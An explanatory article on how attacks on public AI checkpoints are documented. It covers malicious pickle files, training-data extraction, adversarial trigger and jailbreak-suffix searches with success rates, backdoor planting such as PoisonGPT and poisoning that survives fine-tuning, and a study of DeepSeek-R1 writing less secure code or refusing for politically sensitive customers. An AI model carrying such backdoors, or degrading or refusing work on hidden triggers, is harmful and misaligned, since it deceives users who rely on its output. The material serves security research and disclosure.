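# How attacks on public AI model checkpoints are published and catalogued

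## What can be wrong with a public model, and what a catalogue would need to record

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload a trained machine-learning model and anyone else can download it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest hub, had about 2.1 million models in January 2026. Users download a model as a checkpoint, which is a saved set of its weights (the numbers that training produced) from one point in its history, with the files needed to load them. Some checkpoints carry malware. Others give wrong answers because somebody tampered with them, or because the original training left a weakness that an attacker can use. Researchers and security companies regularly publish findings of all these kinds about named models.

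Public records of these findings are scattered across research papers, company blogs, scanner databases and CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the main public register of numbered software vulnerabilities, which rarely lists models. No single authoritative list of attacks on named checkpoints seems to exist, though that is hard to prove. Anyone building one would have to decide what each entry refers to, because a model's name covers a whole folder of files, and its contents change.

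### What a download contains

The largest files in a hub repository hold the model's weights. A configuration file lists properties such as the model's type and the number and size of its layers. Repositories for language models also contain tokenizer files, which define how to cut text into the units that the model works on. Many repositories need no other files, because the user's software already has the code for that type of model.

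Some repositories also contain Python scripts. A configuration file can only describe parts that the loading software supports, so a team that invents a new attention mechanism has to ship the code for it along with the weights. Siddiq and colleagues explain that turning on the `trust_remote_code` setting in Hugging Face's transformers library lets these scripts run with the user's own privileges. DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open reasoning model, came with such a script. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) and in all 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub. Of the 128,487 Python files they collected from five hubs, 67,009 could run when a model loads.

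### One name, many files

A publisher can change a repository at any time. Each change creates a new revision, which is a version of the repository with its own commit identifier. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the download tool fetches the latest version on the main branch unless the user specifies a branch, tag or commit. Branches and tags can move to a later version, so only the full commit identifier always refers to the same revision. Two people who downloaded a model from the same repository a month apart may therefore have different files.

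A file hash is finer-grained. It is a short fingerprint of a single file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* describes a storage system that uses the hash as the file's name, so an edited file is stored under a new name. Small files in git have a SHA-1 hash and large files, which normally include the weights, have a SHA-256 hash, so anyone who quotes a hash should also name the algorithm.

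A revision identifies a version of the repository, and a hash identifies the exact contents of a file. Correcting a typing error in the model's description changes the revision but not the hash of the weights. If someone copies the weights into another account, the publisher, repository and revision all change, but the hash still matches. Converting the weights to another file format changes the hash, although the model behaves exactly as before. Compressing the model to fit a smaller computer changes the hash and, slightly, the behaviour.

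The publisher's name is weaker evidence than any of these. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who register abandoned names that once belonged to respected organisations, and so inherit their reputation. A cryptographic signature on a commit helps, but according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, it establishes where a file came from and does not guarantee that the file is safe.

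### Three kinds of finding

The simplest case is a malicious model file, meaning a model file or accompanying script that runs hostile code on the user's machine. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. One of them opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects out to the attacker's and accepts commands from it. That model was on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads before they caught it. Not every download necessarily produced a victim, since some users may never have loaded the file, and automated tools download models too.

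Altered weights corrupt the model's answers but don't harm the user's computer. Suppose someone takes a public model that sorts product reviews into favourable and unfavourable, trains it a little further on doctored examples, and uploads the result as an improved version. The new model does as well as the original on ordinary reviews, but it labels any review containing a particular odd word as favourable. The word is called a trigger, and the planted behaviour is called a backdoor. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the architecture, the way the model's parts connect, by adding a path that does nothing until the trigger appears.

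A model can have a weakness even if nobody has tampered with it. For example, an image classifier, exactly as its maker published it, may recognise a photograph of a stop sign but report a speed limit after an attacker changes a few pixels. The attacker alters only the photograph, so every hash of the model still matches the maker's original, and an unaltered copy from the most trustworthy source has the same flaw.

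These cases call for different responses. A user who finds hostile code should delete the file and check the computer. If the weights were altered, going back to the original model may be enough. If the original model has the weakness, the user can switch to another model or add some protection around this one. The categories can also overlap, since hostile code that runs on loading could change the weights in memory before the user runs the model. An entry for such a file should record both the hostile code and the change to the weights.

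File scanners mostly look for hostile code. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how tools such as Picklescan and ModelScan check model files for dangerous imports, which are requests to load functions that could do harm. A backdoored weights file need not contain any such import. It can have the same format and size as the clean file and differ only in its numbers, none of which is suspicious on its own. A scanner has even less to find in the stop-sign classifier, because its file is the genuine one.

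Observing a model's system activity as it runs does not reveal a backdoor that only changes the model's answers. Ali and Case built a tool that loads a model, feeds it an input and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a network connection or starting another program. The tool reports a model only when it detects a harmful action of this kind. A backdoor that makes a model misclassify a product review requires no unusual request, so the tool would not report it. Finding the backdoor requires testing the model's answers, which may take a long time if the tester doesn't know the trigger.

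Even for hostile code, a clean result covers only what the scanner examined. Siddiq and colleagues ran four tools in use on Hugging Face (ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit) on the repositories in their study that contained custom code. None reported anything in the code that could run when a model is loaded. The likely reason is that the tools mainly inspect saved model files, and this code was in scripts.

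### How pickle and safetensors work

Much of the trouble with hostile code goes back to pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which PyTorch adopted as its default for weights. A pickle file is closer to a small program than to a table of numbers. Loading one goes roughly like this:

1. The loader reads a series of short instructions, in order.
2. Some instructions place data, such as a number or a piece of text, on a working pile.
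3. Others give the name of a Python function or class, which the loader imports. The file contains only the name, and the function itself comes from the user's own Python installation.
4. A further instruction makes the loader call the function on the data in the pile and keep the result.

Loading a normal weights file in Python's *pickle* format rebuilds the model's arrays of numbers, but the format also allows a malicious file to call a function that executes commands. The hostile code may finish running before the loader returns a model or stops with an error. The *pickle* documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

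Since the names appear in the instructions, a scanner can list them without running the file. Hugging Face does this for each pickle file on its hub and highlights suspicious imports, but warns that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. Another defence is to restrict what the loader accepts. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes PyTorch's `weights_only` setting as allowing only arrays of numbers and a few basic data types. Such restrictions can block harmless files that hold more than weights. PickleBall, a research tool that permits only the functions a given library needs, failed to load 20% of harmless models, according to Ali and Case.

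Safetensors removes the instructions. A file begins with a header, at most 100 MB of structured text, that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array. The rest is raw numbers. The loader reads the header, finds each array and maps it into memory, and the file never supplies a function to call. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default format on the hub. But *DITTO* (2026), which examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories from the past year, still found many pickle-based models. One repository can also offer the same weights in both formats, so a user who wants only safetensors should tell the download tool to skip the pickle files.

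PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading a safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code on the user's machine. This is a fair description of the format, which is a large improvement, but it applies only to the weights file. A model with a backdoor or a weakness from its original training can still be stored as a valid safetensors file. The format also leaves out the code that turns the weights into a working model, and if that code comes from a script in the same repository, the user is still running a stranger's program. Digregorio and colleagues argue more generally that weights-only formats move the question of trust to whoever supplies the architecture.

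The software that reads a model file can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) describes an outside review of the safetensors library, in which two consultants examined the source code from 20 to 24 March 2023. Such a review is good evidence about the library at that date, but not about the contents of any model.

A format can be unsafe even if it doesn't use pickle. Digregorio and colleagues studied Keras and Skops, two Python tools that can save an entire model, including its architecture, with its structure described in JSON, a text format for data. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a crafted model run code when loaded. JSON contains no instructions, but the software used it to decide which Python objects to create, which was enough to make these attacks possible. Safetensors gets most of its safety from not storing the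 architecture.

### Why a finding about a file stays true

When a program has a flaw, its maker usually issues a corrected version and users install it over the old one. For example, an advisory in GitLab's database describes a flaw in the transformers library that let a model's configuration make the library download and run an attacker's code, even when the user had not switched on `trust_remote_code`. Upgrading the library to version 5.3.0 or later closes that route for every model the user loads afterwards.

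A flaw in model weights can rarely be corrected like a faulty line of code, because the model's behaviour comes from a very large number of values acting together. The maker can train the model further or replace it, but the result is a new file with a new hash. The old file keeps its flaw, so if it is true that the file with the old hash contains a backdoor, that will always be true. The old file may also remain available under its old commit identifier, and deleting it from the hub does not remove the copies on users' disks or in other people's repositories.

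The effect of a malicious model file can depend on the version of the software that loads it. One of the Keras vulnerabilities allowed a model's configuration to call Python functions unrelated to Keras, and version 3.9 fixed this by restricting imports to a short list of trusted modules. The newer version blocks a file built to exploit that vulnerability, but an older one still runs it. Many people have older versions. Digregorio and colleagues found that 2023 releases of Keras still drew far more downloads than most of the newer series. An entry about hostile code should therefore name both the file and the software versions in which the code runs.

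### What a useful entry would hold

| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The account that uploaded the files, and any signature | Readers blame the original maker for a stranger's altered copy |
| Repository | The full name on a named hub | Readers confuse models with similar names |
| Revision | The full commit identifier | A later clean version inherits the warning, or a bad one escapes it |
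| File hashes | A hash for each affected file, with the algorithm | Nobody can recognise an exact copy elsewhere |
| Kind of finding | Hostile code, altered weights or architecture, or a weakness as released | Readers apply the wrong remedy |
| Evidence | What the finder did and observed, with software versions | A scanner's suspicion passes for proof |
| Affected derivatives | Copies, conversions and further-trained versions, each with its test result | Users of a renamed copy see no warning |
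| Remedy | Delete, replace, upgrade the loading software, or add protection | Users know of a problem and not what to do |
| Status | Reported, confirmed, disputed or withdrawn, with dates, and whether the file is still online | Old errors survive, and removal looks like a cure |

The evidence an entry needs depends on the kind of finding. For hostile code, a good entry identifies the instruction in the file or the action someone observed when it ran. If the only evidence is a scanner's warning, the entry describes a flagged model, meaning one that a tool marked as suspicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious. A claim of a backdoor needs the model's results with and without the trigger, preferably alongside the clean original's results. For a weakness in the model as released, readers need the test conditions and the success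 rate, because a different prompt, setting or surrounding filter can change the outcome even when the file is the same.

The list of affected derivatives would be the hardest field to fill. People often train public models further and upload the results, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the resulting family trees across 1.86 million Hugging Face models. These trees depend on what uploaders declare. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name their parent and that more than half have no model card, the page that describes a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads to distant derivatives, those at least two rounds of modification away from the original model.

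Hashes can identify only exact copies of a file. One round of further training changes the hash of a full weights file and may or may not remove a backdoor, so each descendant has to be tested separately. A catalogue could list an untested descendant as "derived from an affected model, not tested", but this isn't possible for most descendants because nobody has recorded which models they came from.

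## Published attacks on public models as their makers released them

Much of the research on attacking language models uses unmodified checkpoints. The attacker changes only the input, to find out what the original weights will do. Open checkpoints suit this work because the weights are free, don't change and are available to everyone, so another team can repeat the experiment on the same files. Anyone with the weights can also calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, which is very useful for designing attacks. Models that run only on a company's servers are harder to study. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users can't see which version they are using, and can't reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it.

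### One paper from start to finish

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested whether a language model would repeat pieces of its training text word for word. They chose OpenAI's GPT-2 for two reasons. OpenAI had trained it on public web pages, so anything the attack recovered was already public. OpenAI had also never released its collection of those pages, so the researchers couldn't accidentally use it to design the attack.

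A paper like this normally sets out a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker can see and do. In this paper, the attacker could send text to GPT-2 and read the probabilities it gave to possible next words, but could not look at the weights. This restriction was unnecessary for a model that anyone can download, but it meant that the same attack could work on models available only as an online service.

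To define success, Carlini and colleagues call a string "k-eidetic memorised" if some prompt can extract it from the model and at most k training documents contain it. A phone number that appears on one web page has a k of 1, while a software licence that appears on thousands of pages has a large k, so it is unsurprising that the model can reproduce it.

The attack had four steps:

1. The researchers had the largest GPT-2 write 600,000 passages, using three different ways of starting it off.
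2. They ranked the passages by six measures of how familiar the text seemed to the model.
3. For each of the 18 combinations, they picked 100 passages from the top 1,000, which made 1,800 candidates.
4. One of four authors searched the web for an exact match to each candidate, and OpenAI checked all 1,800 against the training data.

The simplest of the six measures is perplexity:

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

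Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the passage, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each one given those before it. Low perplexity means the model predicted the passage easily. Perplexity alone worked badly because GPT-2 also predicts endless repetition easily. It worked better to compare perplexity with how far an ordinary file compressor could shrink the text. Compressors also shrink repetitive text well, so a passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but the compressor can't shrink much is more likely to be memorised.

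In total, 604 of the 1,800 candidates, about a third, were memorised training text. This rate measures how well the ranking picked out memorised text, not how much of its training data GPT-2 memorised. With the best combination, 67% of candidates were memorised. Forty-six of the memorised passages named individuals outside the news, and 16 gave private people's contact details.

Before publishing, the researchers told OpenAI about their findings. They also got permission to use the paper's main example from the person whose name, address and phone number it shows, partly masked. They released their code. They acknowledged that they could not warn everyone who trains large language models.

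Later work shows how much such numbers depend on effort. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) studied models with public training data, so a program could check their output for memorised text. One billion tokens of output from GPT-Neo 6B contained 591,475 different memorised sequences of 50 tokens. With 500 times as much output, the count passed 30 million. The gap between these counts and the 604 from GPT-2 reflects the difference in methods more than the difference in models.

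### Strings that work on almost any input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text comes with them. They call these strings triggers, but nobody had planted them in the weights. The search solves this problem:

$$\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L(y, f(t; x))\right]$$

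The added string is $t$, $x$ is an ordinary input, $f$ is the model and $y$ is the output the attacker wants. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives that output. Averaging over many inputs makes the string universal. The search starts with a filler word repeated several times and swaps in better tokens until the string works. It chooses them using the model's gradients, which estimate how each replacement would change the loss.

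Wallace and colleagues tuned a six-token string on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using thirty handwritten racist statements as targets. They read 100 samples of the model's output and found explicit racism in 63% of them. The string contained the name of a racial group, so they also tried that word alone, and the figure fell to 2%. On the 345-million-parameter version, which they had not used for tuning, the full string produced explicit racism in 58% of samples.

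The GPT-2 string reads as nonsense, which would make it easy to notice. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later project that builds on this attack, attributes this to the search updating each token separately, and describes later work that generates the whole phrase together so that it reads more naturally.

By 2023, developers were training chat models to refuse harmful requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a similar search could defeat this training. They added a suffix to a harmful request and tuned the suffix to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, since a model that has started to agree tends to continue. Their main targets were Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's output, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

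| Test | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Model produces an exact harmful text, with a suffix tuned for that text | 88% | 57% |
| Model attempts a harmful request, with a suffix tuned for that request | 99% | 56% |
| Model attempts 25 harmful requests, with one suffix tuned on all of them | 100% | 88% |
| Model attempts 100 new harmful requests, with the same suffix | 98% | 84% |

For the last three rows, an attack succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, which sometimes took human judgement to decide. Llama 2 looks much safer than Vicuna in the second row but only a little safer in the last. Oddly, a suffix tuned on 25 requests beat suffixes tailored to single requests, so the 56% may reflect weaknesses in the search more than Llama 2's resistance. Results also depend heavily on the search method. AutoPrompt, an older one, succeeded on only 35% of the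 new requests with Llama 2, so a team that tested with AutoPrompt alone would have thought the model fairly robust.

Zou and colleagues also tested suffixes tuned on open models against commercial models they could reach only through public interfaces. Their results table counts an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked, and gives success rates of 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, so anyone who copies a figure into a catalogue should note where in the paper it appears. They suggest that the attack may have worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. They also published their test set of 500 harmful texts and 500 harmful requests, which other teams can use to test newer models.

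### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

Security companies also publish findings about named models, often as blog posts. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike tested the full 671-billion-parameter model directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers.

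The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. To the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, they added a few words about the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as that it was a bank or a government organisation based in Taiwan. They tried 121 variations and gave the model each task five times with each variation, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model scored the code for vulnerabilities. A person scored 85 of the responses as a check and found that the second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

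With no words added to the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate. CrowdStrike describes this increase as "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. When the customer was Falun Gong, R1 refused in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote the code. Sometimes R1 planned a full answer in its reasoning and then refused. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals must have come from the weights.

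Each variation had 250 responses, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable answers, against about 48 at the original rate. Testing 121 variations will produce some large gaps by chance. CrowdStrike says that several differences were statistically significant, but does not report the tests or any correction for the number of variations. Several politically related terms had the same effect, which strengthens the evidence. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge could see the political words, so they may have affected its judgments too. The post lists the added words but not the 50 tasks or the judge's full instructions, so another team could test the same idea but could not repeat the experiment exactly.

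CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, although code that gets worse when certain words appear looks a lot like a backdoor. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate the sensitive words with something bad. That association could then have affected the code it writes. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to identify the cause. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that DeepSeek "is weaponizing" Chinese regulation, which implies an intention that CrowdStrike does not claim.

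Ordinary training can produce effects that look even more like a backdoor. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single everyday word to the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the pairs that did follow as contradictions. The word was strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, and the model had learned that shortcut without anyone planting it. Showing sabotage in R1 would require evidence of how the behaviour got there, such as doctored training examples. Deliberately altered models are easier to judge, because the researchers who make them can document what they changed.

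### Telling the maker of an open model

In software security, researchers usually tell a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it, so that the maker can act first. AI researchers have partly adopted this practice, called coordinated disclosure. Zou and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing their paper and code. They argued that full publication was justified because the method was simple, any dedicated team could have found it, and handmade attacks were already circulating widely. Cattell and colleagues describe how researchers at Google privately told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, then waited 90 days before publishing. CrowdStrike's post does not mention notifying DeepSeek.

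Advance notice helps less when the weights are public. Zou and colleagues expected the examples in their paper to stop working on the commercial models, because the companies could change their own systems. Meta can release a better Llama, correct the model's documentation and recommend a filter, but the published attack code will keep working on the copies of Llama 2 that people already have unless those people add their own protection.

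A researcher who finds a flaw may also not know whom to tell. Vicuna's developers made it by training one of Meta's Llama models further, so a flaw in Vicuna could come from Meta's weights, the later training or both. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 channels for reporting problems with AI and found that many AI researchers did not know about the available channels. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run four of the 12 and accept reports there only about their own AI systems, while the other eight channels accept reports about any AI system. None of the 12 belongs to Meta, Mistral AI or DeepSeek, but the survey covered only prominent channels and may have left out some that those companies run.

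The reporting forms range from 7 fields to 53, and recipients do not share reports with other organisations by default. Someone who finds an attack that works on ten companies' models may therefore have to fill in ten different forms. Longpre and colleagues say many people post such attacks on social media instead.

### What the disclosure proposals would change

Cattell and colleagues want to change what counts as a reportable problem. CVE's definition of a vulnerability requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which suits a flaw in software better than a biased or unreliable model. They propose the term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The maker would state both in an extended model card. A report would then go through these stages:

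1. The finder submits sample inputs and outputs, and explains how they contradict the card.
2. The maker checks that the samples support the claim, and accepts or rejects the report.
3. If the maker rejects it, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can ask to see the maker's private data.
4. Once a report has been accepted, an automatic system keeps the samples and tests later versions for the same flaw.

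The panel matters because models are expected to make some mistakes. Any spam filter will miss some spam, but an easy way to get any email past it is a flaw. A maker could dismiss a real flaw as normal error, and a finder could make normal error look alarming by choosing unusual samples.

A weakness of this plan is that the maker writes the card, so a maker that wanted fewer complaints could promise less. Cattell and colleagues note that Llama 2 has an extensive card, while the card for Mistral's base model, which other developers are supposed to build on, is sparse. The same behaviour could be a flaw in one model and out of scope for the other. They partly address this with a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, whatever the maker had intended. For DeepSeek-R1, a finder would have to show that writing less secure code for Tibetan customers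 contradicts the model's card or falls within a common use. The second seems easier to show, since many people use language models to write code.

Longpre and colleagues focus on getting reports to the right people. Their system, also called FLARE-AI, accepts reports of every kind of flaw, an approach they took partly from their 2025 proposal. Someone who finds a flaw fills in one form, with 6 required fields and up to 30 in total, and names the affected model. The software produces a machine-readable report, suggests recipients and, if the finder agrees, sends it to the relevant developers, security agencies and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar system in which organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". It also calls for safe harbour, which protects researchers who follow the rules in good faith.

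Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and several of the intended recipients have committed to connecting their systems. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also leave to future work the flaws that further-trained versions inherit from a model, which matter especially for open weights. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so it could deliver a warning about a model without creating a list that other users can search. Cattell and colleagues proposed such a list, called Common Flaws and Exposures and modelled on CVE.

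### Looking up a model by name

Community databases contain some reports on individual models, but most findings about unmodified checkpoints are in papers, model cards and benchmark tables. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data* is one of the more convenient sources because it lists results by model name and size. Model cards can be useful where they exist and the maker wrote them carefully.

Even good papers can use inconsistent or ambiguous model names. Carlini and colleagues list the small GPT-2 at both 124 million and 117 million parameters, and the medium one at both 334 million and 345 million, so a search for one size can miss results for the same model. The name "DeepSeek-R1" causes more confusion because, as CrowdStrike explains, people also use it for smaller models that DeepSeek made by training other base models on R1's answers. CrowdStrike tested one of these, built on a 70-billion-parameter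 Llama, and found that its bias was often more extreme than the full model's.

Searching for a company's name returns even more unrelated material. VentureBeat lists four earlier findings about DeepSeek: an exposed database, flaws in its iPhone app, a jailbreak test in which every attack succeeded, and a study of how easily attackers could hijack agents that use its models. The first two don't affect someone who has only downloaded the weights, but the other two might. The user still has to work out which files the researchers tested. CrowdStrike's post gives the model's name and size, but no commit identifier or file hash.

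## Models that researchers compromise on purpose and publish

CrowdStrike could measure how DeepSeek-R1's code got worse but could not tell why. Researchers who study planted behaviour avoid this problem by planting the behaviour themselves. They alter a public model and publish what they did, sometimes with the altered weights. Nearly all publicly documented backdoored weights seem to come from this kind of work, and many are hosted on the same hubs as ordinary models.

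### How a demonstration is built

Most demonstrations follow the same steps:

1. The researchers start from a model that people already trust.
2. They alter its weights.
3. They run the original and the altered model on ordinary tests, and show that the scores hardly differ.
4. They give the altered model an input that contains the trigger, and show the planted behaviour.

Researchers usually alter the weights by poisoned fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a mixture of ordinary and doctored examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, made four backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model. Ordinary instructions made up 90% of the training data, and the other 10% contained examples with the trigger and near-misses, which resemble the trigger but get a normal answer.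 One model quotes the villain of the Harry Potter books when a user sounds obsessed with the series. The near-misses teach it to answer normally when a user merely mentions the books.

Researchers can instead edit the weights directly, by calculating a change to a small part of them that will alter one particular answer. This requires little or no further training.

The third step matters because damage to the model can reveal the backdoor. The original model's results also matter in the fourth step, because a review classifier sometimes labels a bad review favourable by mistake, and researchers shouldn't count those mistakes as successes for the backdoor.

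### PoisonGPT

The best-known demonstration came from the company Mithril Security in July 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they edited an open language model to give a false answer about the first moon landing and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a misleading name.

They started from GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, and used a published technique called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME changes one weight matrix in the model:

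$$W' = W + uv^\top$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, and $u$ and $v$ are two lists of numbers. For an internal input $x$, the edited layer produces $Wx + u(v^\top x)$. ROME sets $v$ so that $v^\top x$ is large when the text is about the chosen subject and close to zero otherwise, so most other answers should stay the same. It sets $u$ to make the model more likely to state the new fact.

Huynh and Hardouin changed the model's answer about the first man to land on the moon to Yuri Gagarin, who was the first person in space but never went to the moon. In their hypothetical example, a school downloads the model to build a history chatbot, and a student asks it who first set foot on the moon. The chatbot gives the false answer but answers the next question correctly.

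Huynh and Hardouin ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, to show that ordinary testing would miss the edit. The models' accuracies differed by only 0.1%, so a hub that screened uploads with ToxiGen would have treated them alike. This is weak evidence for the wider claim that the model stayed accurate on everything except the target, because a test about toxic language wouldn't be expected to detect a false statement about the moon. They report no test of general knowledge, and don't show how the model handled reworded versions of the question or questions about Neil Armstrong.

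Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to a new account called "EleuterAI", which is the real group's name without the "h". They acknowledge that this trick relies on a user's mistake, and that Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the article came out, which they attribute to their public admission that the model was malicious. They then offered a copy for testing under Mithril Security's account. The copy was still called gpt-j-6B, so its name didn't distinguish it from EleutherAI's model.

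The article gives no upload date, removal date or download count. It mentions no advance warning to Hugging Face or EleutherAI. It shows that someone could upload such a model in 2023, but not how many people it would have deceived.

Mithril Security also used the article to promote AICert, a tool meant to give cryptographic proof of which data and code produced a model, and twice invited readers to join its waiting list. This casts little doubt on the edit itself, since the article includes the code and readers could try the model, but it may have affected how Huynh and Hardouin described the problem. They write that there is no way to know where models come from, although anyone who compared the account name or the file hashes with EleutherAI's would have caught this fake without AICert. The tool would be more useful against a tampered model whose maker has no trusted original to compare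 it with.

### Backdoors that survive further training

Mithril's imaginary school used the model unchanged, but many people train a downloaded model further on their own data, which might erase a planted behaviour. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tested whether a backdoor could survive this further training. They chose a string first and changed the weights to make it work, whereas Wallace and colleagues had kept the weights fixed and searched for a string that worked on them.

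The attacker in their study publishes a poisoned base model and then loses control of it. The victim trains it for a task such as filtering spam, using settings the attacker doesn't know. This later training can pull the weights away from the values that make the backdoor work, so Kurita and colleagues added a penalty when they planted it:

$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\left(0,\ -\nabla L_P(\theta)^\top \nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\right)$$

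The weights are $\theta$. The loss $L_P$ is small when the trigger works, and $L_{FT}$ is small when the model does the victim's task well. If the inner product of the two losses' gradients is negative, a training step that helps with the victim's task will weaken the backdoor. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, pushes the weights towards values where the two goals don't conflict.

Kurita and colleagues also changed the trigger words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. They replaced each one with the average embedding of ten words that the model already linked to the desired answer, such as words of praise, so the triggers had a similar link from the start. The triggers were rare two-letter strings that would hardly ever appear in the victim's data, so further training would barely change these embeddings.

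They tried the full method on BERT, a widely used language model from Google. The scores below are percentages measured after the victim's training. The ordinary score is accuracy for sentiment and F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, for the other two tasks.

| Task | Ordinary score, clean model | Ordinary score, poisoned model | Trigger works, attacker had the victim's data | Trigger works, attacker had only similar data |
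|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 92.9 | 92.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Detecting toxic posts | 80.2 | 79.3 | 100 | 96.7 to 100 |
| Detecting spam | 99.0 | 98.8 | 57.8 | 60.5 |

The third column shows results for an attacker who had the victim's data. When the attacker had only similar data, the ordinary spam score fell to 68.8, which anyone who tested the filter would have noticed. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is harder to attack because junk emails contain so many obvious signs that one odd word can't outweigh them.

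The victim's settings also mattered. With a learning rate two and a half times as high and smaller batches of examples, the trigger worked on 63.1% of negative reviews when the attacker had the victim's data, and on 50.0% to 55.8% when the attacker did not. These settings also lowered the clean model's accuracy by two points. Further training is therefore an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, even when the victim accepts losing some accuracy. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes a similar point about newer models, citing work at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor.

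In another experiment, the triggers were the names of five technology companies. The poisoned model labelled every negative review containing the names as positive, and kept an accuracy of 92%. This version seems more practical than the odd two-letter strings. People who review a company's product usually mention the company, so the attacker wouldn't have to add anything to the text.

### A competition to find the triggers

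Researchers can plant backdoors in models and challenge other people to find them. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes one such contest, which used five compromised copies of Llama-2-7B, each with its own secret string. The models refused harmful requests unless the request ended with that copy's string.

The organisers planted the strings during safety training. At this stage, people normally compare two answers to a request and mark the safer one as better. To imitate a dishonest worker, the organisers added the secret string to some harmful requests and marked the *harmful* answer as better. A model trained this way learns to give safe answers unless the request contains the string. The organisers poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found that 5% was enough.

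For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The average scores for the five models summed to 12.0 with no string and −37.7 with the planted strings. Of the 12 valid entries, the best scored −33.4 and the second best −29.7. The runner-up found one planted string exactly, and another except for its final punctuation mark.

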